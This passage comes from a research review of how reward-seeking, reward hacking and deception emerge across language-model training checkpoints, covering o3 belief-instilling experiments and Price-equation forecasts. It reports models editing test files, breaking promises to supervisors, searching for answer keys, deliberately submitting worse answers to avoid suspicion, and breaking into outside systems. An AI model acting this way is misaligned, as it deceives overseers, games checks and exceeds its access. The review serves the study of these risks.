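In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used the same passages and also asked about plain facts. OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters learned to report where the object started and ended up before it learned to predict where the characters would look. One would expect that order, but the model still couldn't reliably name who had first put the object away, which it should need to know to work out what that person believes. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance. Their training ended at about 300 billion tokens, roughly where the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model began to succeed, so we can't tell whether longer training would have helped.

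We found no study that tracks across pretraining checkpoints when models develop situational awareness, learn to recognize tests, or learn to plan actions over several steps. The multistep arithmetic in Liu and colleagues' tasks is the closest thing to planning that we found, but a model can do arithmetic without choosing actions for their consequences.

Suitable tests of situational awareness already exist. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes 1,200 multiple-choice questions that ask a model to judge from clues in a text whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found models and people largely agreed about which scenarios looked real, and that identified giveaways such as unusually formal exchanges. Researchers could put questions like these to the public OLMo checkpoints, as they did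 with the belief stories. Until someone does, we won't know whether situational awareness comes before or after the ability to model beliefs. The order could affect whether trainers get a chance to correct a model's goals before it can hide them.

### From predicting text to pursuing outcomes

Premise 2 is well supported for word statistics. Models learn these in the same order across sizes, seeds and architectures, and researchers can predict that order because they can measure a pattern's complexity by counting its words. Models also learn skills in a fairly consistent order, but nobody derived that order from a measure of complexity. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual measures of a function's complexity can't rank tasks. No one has a measure that puts a proxy heuristic and a deceptive strategy on the same scale as single words and word pairs.

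The prediction task itself may cause much of the order. Michaelov and colleagues note that common words are likely to occur again, as are words that often follow a particular phrase, so learning these patterns helps any system predict text. That would explain why changing the architecture makes so little difference. It also gives a reason to expect a different order when reinforcement learning replaces prediction with reward, because a pattern is then useful only if it affects the grader's score.

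Pretraining also doesn't reward a model for deceiving anyone. If a swindler in a story is about to lie to a customer, the model lowers its loss by assigning the lie a high probability, and the loss doesn't depend on whether a reader believes it. A checkpoint that predicts such lies well has learned something a deceptive strategy could use, but this isn't evidence that the model has adopted one.

Sycophancy allows a more direct comparison, because some models are already sycophantic during pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured how well a checkpoint predicts which questions the finished model will give way on when a user pushes back. On its scale, 0 means the checkpoint adds nothing beyond what the model's answers without pressure already show, and 1 means a perfect match. Pretraining checkpoints from three model families never scored above 0.15, even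 when they gave way often. The K2-Horizon family gave way from its first published checkpoint and had a fairly stable pattern midway through training, but that pattern predicted little about the finished model. The final pattern formed only in the later stages of training, when developers taught the models how to respond to people.

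## What checkpoints from reinforcement learning show about deceptive behaviour

If models move from crude heuristics to deception once a grader starts to reward them, checkpoints from reinforcement learning should show the shift, but few developers publish checkpoints. The fullest evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, who tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 in July 2026. The checkpoints came from a run that trained o3's capabilities without safety training, so none is the model that OpenAI released.

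### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

The belief test from the first section changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues first instilled only one party's preference at a time, in models they had trained to please a particular party. The models changed their coding style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' reasoning showed why. For example, when one model's documents claimed that EU law favoured a certain way of writing Python lists, the model, which had learned to please OpenAI's leadership, inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style.

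A model whose only goal is to help its user could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also mentions the possibility that training on many documents about a style makes that style more salient to the model. In either case, the model would change its style even though pleasing the grader was not its goal.

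The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model on documents in which the grader and users prefer different coding styles. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line of Python, and users prefer for-loops, which build it one item at a time. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The first copy should write more comprehensions than the second if the model seeks reward, and fewer if it serves its users. Both copies train on equal amounts of text about each style, so if exposure to a style were all that mattered, they should use each style about equally often.

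Let *R*₁ be the share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and *R*₂ the share when the other party does. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)]

A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader's preference. Log-odds help when a style is very rare or very common, because a percentage near 0 cannot fall much and one near 100 cannot rise much. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 80%. Log-odds are undefined if a style appears in every program or in none, so the researchers add two imaginary programs to the counts, one with the style and one without it.

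The researchers trained each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, including news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. These describe what each party wants but never show an AI model acting on it, because the copy might then just imitate that model. The documents cover three choices of style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors or stops at the first one. The four parties are the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which is a control that should matter little. Combining six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions gives 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint.

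### Checking the measure on models with known aims

A gap in the grader's favour would mean little if every model showed one. To check whether they do, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for the chosen party and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this party looked like its own aim, and trained it on the result.

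On short Python tasks, each version followed the preferences of the party it had learned to please. For example, the version that had learned to please the grader wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users didn't than when users preferred them and the grader didn't.

The results were less convincing for the version fine-tuned to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and that this version had learned its aim least well. It had still moved towards users from the original, so the measure seems better at detecting a change in a model than at identifying which party the model favours overall. The fine-tuning was also light, and may have taught surface habits that are easier to detect than a preference developed over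 a long training run.

A more demanding check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) as the grader. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. These are the average gaps in the grader's favour for comprehensions on short Python tasks:

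| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests. Redwood's researchers had also formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. Results for the other styles and tasks were mostly in the same direction, though Kimi's were unclear on one set of tasks.

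The comparison of Redwood's models before and after their training is evidence that training a model to reward-hack can make it more reward-seeking, but the two behaviours are distinct. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on its unit tests but does the task properly because it expects a grader to catch it. This model is reward-seeking but doesn't reward-hack. Because the comparison doesn't include checkpoints from during training, we can't tell whether Redwood's models first learned to edit tests and then to think about graders, or the other way round.

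### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to o3, using 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these involve a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a safety report or switch off a monitor, but for this comparison the researchers looked only at the style of the code.

On average, the later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against each of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gaps between those three changed much less. The table shows the estimated probability that the grader's advantage was larger at the latest checkpoint than at the earliest. A value of 0.5 would mean that a fall was as likely as a rise.

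| Tasks | Against users | Against leadership | Against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The change in the grader's advantage over users varied a good deal between tasks, and in the ethical dilemmas the advantage probably fell. In the ten sets of tasks that aren't listed separately, 20 of the 30 comparisons had a probability above 0.95. The researchers don't know why the rise was weaker on some tasks.

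The checkpoints may have differed in how often they recalled the documents. A model that doesn't recall the grader's preferences can't act on them, even if it is strongly disposed to. Among the longest fifth of the latest checkpoint's responses on the ten dilemma tasks, about 11% mentioned the documents, compared with 1% for the earliest checkpoint.

The researchers repeated the analysis using only responses in which the model correctly recalled a preference. The average advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. But this left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's responses on each of the ten dilemma tasks, so the comparison depends on very few cases. Almost everything the models recalled was also about the grader, so the small changes between the other parties are less reassuring than they first appear. However, thinking about the grader more often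 may be part of becoming a reward-seeker rather than a rival explanation.

Random variation between fine-tuning runs is less of a worry. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning run five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions varied by only four to six points, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

The o3 trend belongs at reward-seeking on the ladder of behaviours from the first section, because a quotation mark doesn't deceive anyone. The trend also doesn't explain why reward makes some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) approaches that question by measuring the pressures that training puts on those traits.

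### A promise to the supervisor

Højmark and colleagues tested honesty with a coding task that the model can finish only by using a restricted file-editing tool. To get access, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It must then either break its promise or fail the task.

This time the documents set honesty against finishing the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers ran each copy about 300 times, with these rates of promise-breaking:

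| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing raised the model's odds of breaking a promise about twofold at the early checkpoint and 68-fold at the late one. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

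Both checkpoints were already willing to break promises before the researchers fine-tuned them on any documents, and beliefs about the grader had more influence at the late checkpoint. The doubling in the first column doesn't mean that promise-breaking doubled during training. Before fine-tuning, the early checkpoint broke its promise far more often than either of its fine-tuned copies did (40% and 24%). The researchers suspect that documents about honesty made both copies think more about keeping promises. At the late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing stayed close to its original rate.

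The second column is in some ways more troubling. The late checkpoint kept its promise more reliably than the early one when both believed that the grader rewards honesty. Someone who tested only copies with that belief would have concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model more honest.

Some of these broken promises meet the definition of goal-directed deception. In one response from the late checkpoint, which the researchers selected as a clear example, the model reasons that the unit tests will fail unless it edits the file. It then writes, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and edits the file without telling the user. This response fits the definition because the model represents an outcome and misleads someone to bring it about. A broken promise without such reasoning is harder to classify, because the model might have meant to keep the promise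 and then followed a habit of finishing tasks.

The 16-point gap at the earliest checkpoint in the study is also large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the grader already had some influence on honesty by then.

### The visible signs did not rise in step

Someone who had only read the models' reasoning would have missed most of this change. In separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that both checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one test, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even ones, and the late checkpoint answers 4. The researchers labelled the transcripts with another AI model and describe its labels as noisy.

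When the models could run commands, they searched for grading scripts or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of runs, and the late checkpoint did so more often. A forecaster tracking these searches would have seen reward-seeking grow, even though it stayed level in the models' written reasoning.

The researchers also tried stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt, which takes much less compute than fine-tuning. Both checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not favour it consistently more than the early one. When the preferences were in the user's message, the grader's advantage over OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 points at the early checkpoint to 48 at the late one, while its advantage over users rose from 56 to 69. When the preferences were elsewhere in the prompt, the grader's advantages were larger at the early checkpoint.

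The researchers' main explanation is that the late checkpoint reasoned more about whether it was in a test, so it sometimes responded to what it thought the test was for. It was also worse at following instructions in general. Results from the prompt version can be fragile. A later OpenAI model, gpt-5.5, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but adding one line that made the task look like a puzzle changed these to 9 and 5 points against the grader.

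These are good reasons to prefer the fine-tuning method, although the researchers also argue for it on the grounds that it produced the rise they expected, which is partly circular. The results from Redwood's models give better support, because the researchers had independent evidence of what those models had learned.

### No effect in Olmo 3

All the o3 checkpoints came from a single training run, so replications matter. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

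If this result is right, reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking, and a forecast based on o3 may not transfer to other training runs. Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, so Olmo 3 would be an exception.

A failure of the method could also produce a null result. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they worked reliably, so they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. Kimi K2.5 showed almost no preference for the grader before Redwood's training, perhaps because documents about OpenAI's grader had little effect on another company's model. Researchers could test for this kind of failure by training a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader and checking whether the method detects the change. If it did, the original null result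 would be much more convincing.

Other work on Olmo 3 found that reinforcement learning does affect a related ability. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often checkpoints mention that they might be in a test on five safety benchmarks. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose sharply in supervised fine-tuning, collapsed when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again in reinforcement learning. Two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, and the version trained longer mentions tests roughly twice as often.

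A forecaster who treated such remarks as a warning would have seen the warning appear, disappear and appear again. The model may have recognised tests throughout and only changed how often it said so. If the null result also holds, Olmo 3 became more likely to mention tests without becoming more responsive to what a grader wants, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model. Test awareness would then be a poor predictor of when reward-seeking begins, just as a probe can find a feature that a network never uses.

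### When reward hacking spreads

Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to its training tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed this in 2025 with the kind of reinforcement learning that a developer uses to make its products. Models rewarded for behaviour that their developers hadn't intended also began to misbehave on prompts unlike those in training, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

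Højmark and colleagues describe one explanation, in which a model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. This would explain why inoculation prompting helps. In this method, developers tell the model during training that they want the unintended behaviour. The model still cheats, but it is now following instructions, and it misbehaves less elsewhere. Models trained this way can still generalise in undesirable ways.

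Two models can learn the same hack, in the same tasks and with the same reward, and then behave differently because inoculation prompting gave only one of them permission to use it. The hack's complexity can't explain that difference, so a forecaster would also need to know how each model understood what it was doing.

The 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment* prompted follow-up work on public models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracked both reward hacking and misalignment over the training steps of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The most egregious examples came from experiments that used prompting, while some models trained on synthetic documents misbehaved more often overall. Curves like these could show which behaviour rises first, but not whether it caused the other. "Misalignment" here also covers any bad behaviour that a judge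 flags, including openly malicious answers that deceive no one, so it has no fixed place on the ladder.

### Grader awareness and cheating in newer models

Developers have reported related behaviour in models newer than o3. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that early training checkpoints of its Claude Opus 4.8 model guessed what a grader would check and adjusted their output to suit. In about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, a monitor of the model's activations also detected awareness of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

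Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented tasks with an easily exploited grader differently from other tasks. This difference grew over training, and so did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic altered the model's activations to suppress its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation was therefore affecting the model's behaviour, as it would have to if the model were seeking reward.

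The effects were fairly mild, though. In further passages of the system card, quoted in a reader's comment on Højmark and colleagues' forum post, Anthropic reports that the awareness usually looked like a passive belief that someone would grade the work. Suppressing it mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders reward, and Anthropic saw no egregious rise in misaligned behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also caution that grader awareness is not a direct measure of reward-seeking, but they consider it consistent with the trend in o3.

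The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is much closer to the poker player's bluff than to the opossum playing dead, because the model made its answer worse to influence what a checker would believe. It is the clearest example here of a model deceiving the people who assess it, but it is a single episode, and the behaviour may have been aimed only at getting a score that nobody would question.

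It is harder to say how often the newest models cheat. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret test set. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. That ranking may not hold on other tasks, and developers have since released stronger models. Detected cheating can also fall because a model gets better at hiding it, which may happen if developers penalise what it writes in its reasoning.

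Meinke sees the same motive in an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Training had presumably never rewarded them for doing that, so he concludes that they came up with the idea while pursuing a high score. That is plausible, but a model with a strong habit of finishing tasks might also break in. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to change what the model believed about its score and see whether it still broke in.

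### Concealment after adversarial training

Few studies have tracked concealment itself across stages of training. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* does this for a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. This one exploits the biases of a reward model, a grader that predicts human preferences, and hides that it is doing so. The model organism appears to be the one from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

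Its training had three stages. A version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters first learned about the biases from synthetic documents. It then learned to exploit them, and finally to resist questions about what it was doing. Hoffend compared the three resulting checkpoints using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of separate features. An earlier analysis had picked out 43 features that were more active in responses that conceal the flaw than in responses that confess it. Hoffend followed four of them. The figures show how much more active each one was on concealing responses:

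| Feature | After the documents | After learning to exploit | After learning to resist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting with appreciation | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Deflecting with a stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Strongest effect of training | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| Changes direction | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection features distinguished concealment from confession only after the last stage. Learning to exploit the grader wasn't enough to produce them. The third feature was strongest at the beginning, then nearly vanished and partly returned. Hoffend interprets it as a crude impulse to hide, which was later replaced by more structured deflection. That would fit the forecast that simple strategies come first, but it is an interpretation of only one feature.

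The study covers a single model organism and a small selection of features. Its evidence is correlational, because Hoffend did not switch the features off to see whether the model stopped concealing. All three checkpoints also processed the same set of ready-made responses, so the figures reflect how each checkpoint represents text that conceals something, rather than how often it would conceal something itself. The dataset's name suggests that it came from the final stage of training. If so, the last checkpoint had already been trained on these responses, and it would not be surprising if it represented them differently.

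Hoffend also tested whether the finished model's answers depend on who is judging them. The prompts attributed a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers, and the answers matched the preference 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of the time, respectively. Hoffend takes this as a sign that the model follows any stated preference, and that its concealment is probably a learned response rather than a strategy aimed at graders.

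The test was probably too crude to show this. It had no condition without a stated preference, and the scoring code counts any answer with more than three line breaks as using bullet points, so many answers would have matched anyway. Two of the rates are exactly 600 out of 750, which is what we would see if the code always found a match for four of the five preferences and never for the fifth. The test also never put two judges in conflict, which is what made the o3 measurements informative.

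With these reservations, exploitation in this model counts as reward hacking, and its concealment looks closest to conditioned falsehood. The feature evidence also calls for caution because, in Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, sparse autoencoders did not reveal the grader awareness that other methods detected. The absence of a feature at an early stage therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the corresponding ability.

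### Why none of these results dates the start of scheming

The o3 study comes closest to recording change over time, but its earliest checkpoint is too late to show when the tendencies it measures began. By then the model already wrote about graders, searched for their files, and broke promises somewhat more often when it believed that the grader would approve. Those tendencies may have begun early in reinforcement learning or before it. Højmark and colleagues also give only the order of the checkpoints, not the number of steps between them, so readers can't work out from the published results how fast reward-seeking grew, let alone when more advanced deceptive behaviour might appear.

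The belief test also can't distinguish a schemer from a model that wants reward for its own sake, since both follow the grader. The late checkpoint broke a promise even when it had learned that OpenAI's leadership treats dishonesty as unacceptable, which is weak evidence against careful scheming. A model trying to stay hidden would have reason to worry about the leadership finding out, but it might also reason that only the grader can change its weights. Carlsmith's honest test would more directly separate schemers from plain reward-seekers.

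In model organisms, researchers' training choices determine when a behaviour appears. Hoffend's deflection features appeared in the third stage because that stage trained the model to deflect questions. If that stage had come first, the features might have appeared first. Redwood's models show that reward-seeking can grow when a grader accepts cheating, but Redwood chose a grader that accepted it.

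These runs do not test even the most modest version of the forecast, that proxy heuristics come before goal-directed deception, because the researchers did not measure both at the same checkpoints. They could do so by tracking a single behaviour, such as marking difficult tests so that the computer skips them, which some models learn to do. Starting from the first steps of reinforcement learning, researchers could give two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about whether the grader accepts skipped tests. As long as both copies skip tests equally often, the behaviour is probably a heuristic. If the rates later differ, the model has begun to skip tests because of what it believes about the grader, and the first checkpoint with a difference would show when that change happened.

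## Whether reward and starting frequency predict better than simplicity

Suppose a coding model skips difficult tests in a few of its attempts, sometimes out of habit and sometimes because it expects the grader not to notice. Reinforcement learning will strengthen whichever kind of attempt gets more reward. If we knew how often the model made each kind and how much reward each received, we might be able to predict which would spread without asking which was simpler.

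Reward and starting frequency are the basis for a rival to the forecast based on simplicity. A trait, meaning any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity, should spread during reinforcement learning if it correlates with higher reward and already appears in some of the model's outputs.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a model in training, with the model's possible outputs in place of organisms.

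Give each output a score *s* for the trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω. The average score *T* then changes by

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω · Δ*s*]

The first term is the covariance between the trait and success, meaning a gain in probability. It is positive if the outputs that gain probability tend to have more of the trait. The second, the transmission term, covers changes in the outputs' own scores. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a flattering reply is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can matter for internal traits, because the same reply may produce different activations after an update.

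For example, suppose 20% of a model's replies are flattering and a training step makes each of them 10% more likely. The factor is 1.1 for these replies and must average 0.975 for the rest, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.02, and flattery rises from 20% to 22%.

### How long a rare trait takes to spread

When a trait is either present or absent, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in ω between outputs that have the trait and outputs that don't, where *p* is the trait's frequency. Suppose training multiplies each output's probability by an amount that depends on its reward, and let *D* be the reward advantage of outputs with the trait. In continuous time,

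d*p*/d*t* = *Dp*(1 − *p*)

The time at which half of all outputs have the trait is

*t*½ = (1/*D*) · ln[(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀]

where *p*₀ is the starting frequency. If *D* is 0.2, a trait that starts at 10% gets there at about *t* = 11 and one that starts at 0.1% at about *t* = 34.5. A trait that no output shows never grows, however well it would pay.

This has the same form as the mode equation for matrix factorization, which becomes d*u*/d*t* = 2*su*(1 − *u*) when *u* is the fraction of a mode that the network has learned, with 2*s* in place of *D*. Neither equation includes a strategy's description length. The resemblance is only an analogy, because *u* describes the weights of a linear network and *p* describes a share of a model's outputs. A mode's strength is also fixed by the data, while *D* depends on the grader and on what else the model produces, so it can shrink or change sign during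 training.

Language models choose tokens with a softmax function, which turns numerical scores into probabilities, and ordinary policy-gradient training adjusts those scores using the attempts that the model happens to make. It therefore learns slowly about anything it rarely tries. For a simple choice between two options with a single adjustable score, the equation becomes

d*p*/d*t* = *Dp*²(1 − *p*)²

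These are the times to reach half of all outputs when *D* is 0.2:

| Starting frequency | Multiplicative updates | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 66 |
| 1% | 23 | 541 |
| 0.1% | 34.5 | 5,064 |
| 0 | never | never |

Time units differ between columns, so times can only be compared within a column. Starting at 0.1% instead of 10% makes the wait about three times as long with multiplicative updates and 76 times as long with the softmax gradient. For a rare trait, the softmax time is close to 1/(*Dp*₀), so halving the starting frequency delays the trait about as much as halving its reward advantage.

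A real language model gives almost every possible output some tiny probability, so "absent" in practice means too rare for training to sample. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that a reward function can evaluate only the motives that the model explores.

### Rising without causing reward

A trait can spread even if it doesn't increase reward. Suppose 40% of a model's correct answers contain a table but only 20% of its wrong ones do, and the grader checks only correctness. If training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, the share of answers with tables rises from 30% to 38%. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to a Soviet geneticist's experiment in which foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and curled tails within a few generations.

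Their first test was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of reward. The researchers also gave some actions a trait and varied how common it was among the good ones. The trait spread when it was associated with high quality and declined when it was associated with low quality, although the reward was the same in every version. This is the cleanest evidence that a trait can become more common without causing reward, because the researchers themselves set what caused reward. With so few actions, they could also calculate every term of the Price equation exactly, and its predictions matched the observed curves.

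Soubki and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model was right. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong answer.

When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test by the end of training. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. So the model became sycophantic when agreeing with the user was a good way to find the answer. This makes sycophancy more a proxy heuristic that helped earn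 reward than a passenger like the foxes' ears.

At the end of training, the Price estimate of the change in sycophancy was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, averaged over three runs. The estimate was also accurate for internal traits. Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on word problems and tracked 15 sparse autoencoder features. They read these features from the twelfth layer and trained only later layers, which kept the transmission term at zero. Across updates, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

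Hitchhiking could produce something that looks like deception. If programs that work usually come with a confident report that all the tests passed, rewarding working programs could make such reports more common, and the model might start attaching them to programs that fail. It would then mislead its users without aiming to, much like the model with the Alice habit.

### Accounting for a change and forecasting one

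These close matches are limited evidence of predictive power, because calculating how a trait would change during a training step required the model from after that step. To calculate ω, Soubki and colleagues sampled responses from the model before the step and then measured how likely the updated model was to give the same responses. The equation is also true by definition for any training method that only redistributes probability among existing outputs, so the experiments tested whether a limited sample gives good estimates of its terms. Soubki and colleagues themselves describe the equation as accounting rather than forecasting.

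In one study, internal features that correlated positively with reward before training generally rose during training, and those that correlated negatively generally fell. The starting correlation did not predict how far a feature would move. Most of the movement was over within three to five steps, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

Apollo Research and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in December 2026. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on more than one reinforcement learning pipeline. They hope such measurements will give people a shared way to test arguments about why traits spread, which are now mostly qualitative, and help developers remove the pressure that favours a misaligned trait. Identifying a pressure after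 a change helps developers remove it, but a forecast would also need a rule for how the pressure will change as the model changes.

The simplest rule is that *D* stays constant during training, as in the worked example. Researchers can then measure *D* and *p*₀ in the starting model, solve the equation, and check whether training follows the resulting curve.

### Forecasts from the starting model

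Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast of this kind for a language model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of the response.

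Before reinforcement learning began, Reflection AI scored a few dozen groups to find how common a behaviour was and how many standard deviations *g* its reward stood above the alternatives. Its equation for the behaviour's log-odds *L* is

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*cgp*(1 − *p*)

where *c* is a learning constant. This is equivalent to the softmax equation above apart from the constants. Reflection AI estimated *c* from one completed run and reused it for the others.

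A matching equation for the reward predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. The best alternative predictor, the rate at which the starting model succeeds at least once in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The report gives no such correlation for unwanted behaviour. According to the report, though, the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour, such as excessive formatting or responses that follow a rigid template, would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection AI used these predictions to choose filters and changes to the reward.

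The same report has a practical example of a trait that was too rare for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Reflection AI wanted its model to decline questions it couldn't answer, but the model almost never did. The company therefore fine-tuned it on examples of declining before reinforcement learning.

A more direct test concerns ways of fooling a grader. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept absurd answers. One accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. The researchers collected 14 patterns of this kind and defined a pattern's exposure as

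exposure = *N* × *p*₀ × *f*

where *N* is the number of responses per training step, *p*₀ is how often the starting model produces the pattern, and *f* is how often the judge accepts it. This is the expected number of times per step that training rewards the pattern.

Without help, the model hardly ever produced any of them. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fitted one of the patterns, and in three control runs none spread within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to the fine-tuning data in different proportions, calculated the exposures, and recorded them before reinforcement learning. The model went on to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. This is how often each score correctly named the first pattern to spread:

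| Score | Main runs (12) | Runs with two added patterns (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| Acceptance by the judge alone | 6 | 2 |
| Starting frequency alone | 2 | 4 |

In the runs with two added patterns, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. In four of these runs, the winning pattern was at least 3.6 times as common as the other, which outweighed its lower acceptance rate. In the other two, the judge accepted the winning pattern about three times as often, which outweighed its lower frequency.

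The timing also fits the softmax equation fairly well. In the main runs, the step at which the first pattern took hold was almost exactly proportional to one over its exposure, much like the 1/(*Dp*₀) timing for rare traits. Lyu and colleagues used this relationship to predict a range of steps for later runs. All nine correctly predicted winners took hold within their ranges, although those in the two-pattern runs did so at only 62% to 73% of the central estimate.

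This forecast is stronger than any based on simplicity in the earlier sections because it specifies both the behaviour and the approximate step during reinforcement learning. The experiments also give some direct evidence against a forecast based on simplicity alone. In runs with the same judge, changing how often each pattern appeared in the fine-tuning data changed which one won. A ranking by complexity would have predicted the same winner each time, since the patterns were the same. However, Lyu and colleagues didn't test complexity as a rival score, and all their patterns were short enough that complexity may have made little difference.

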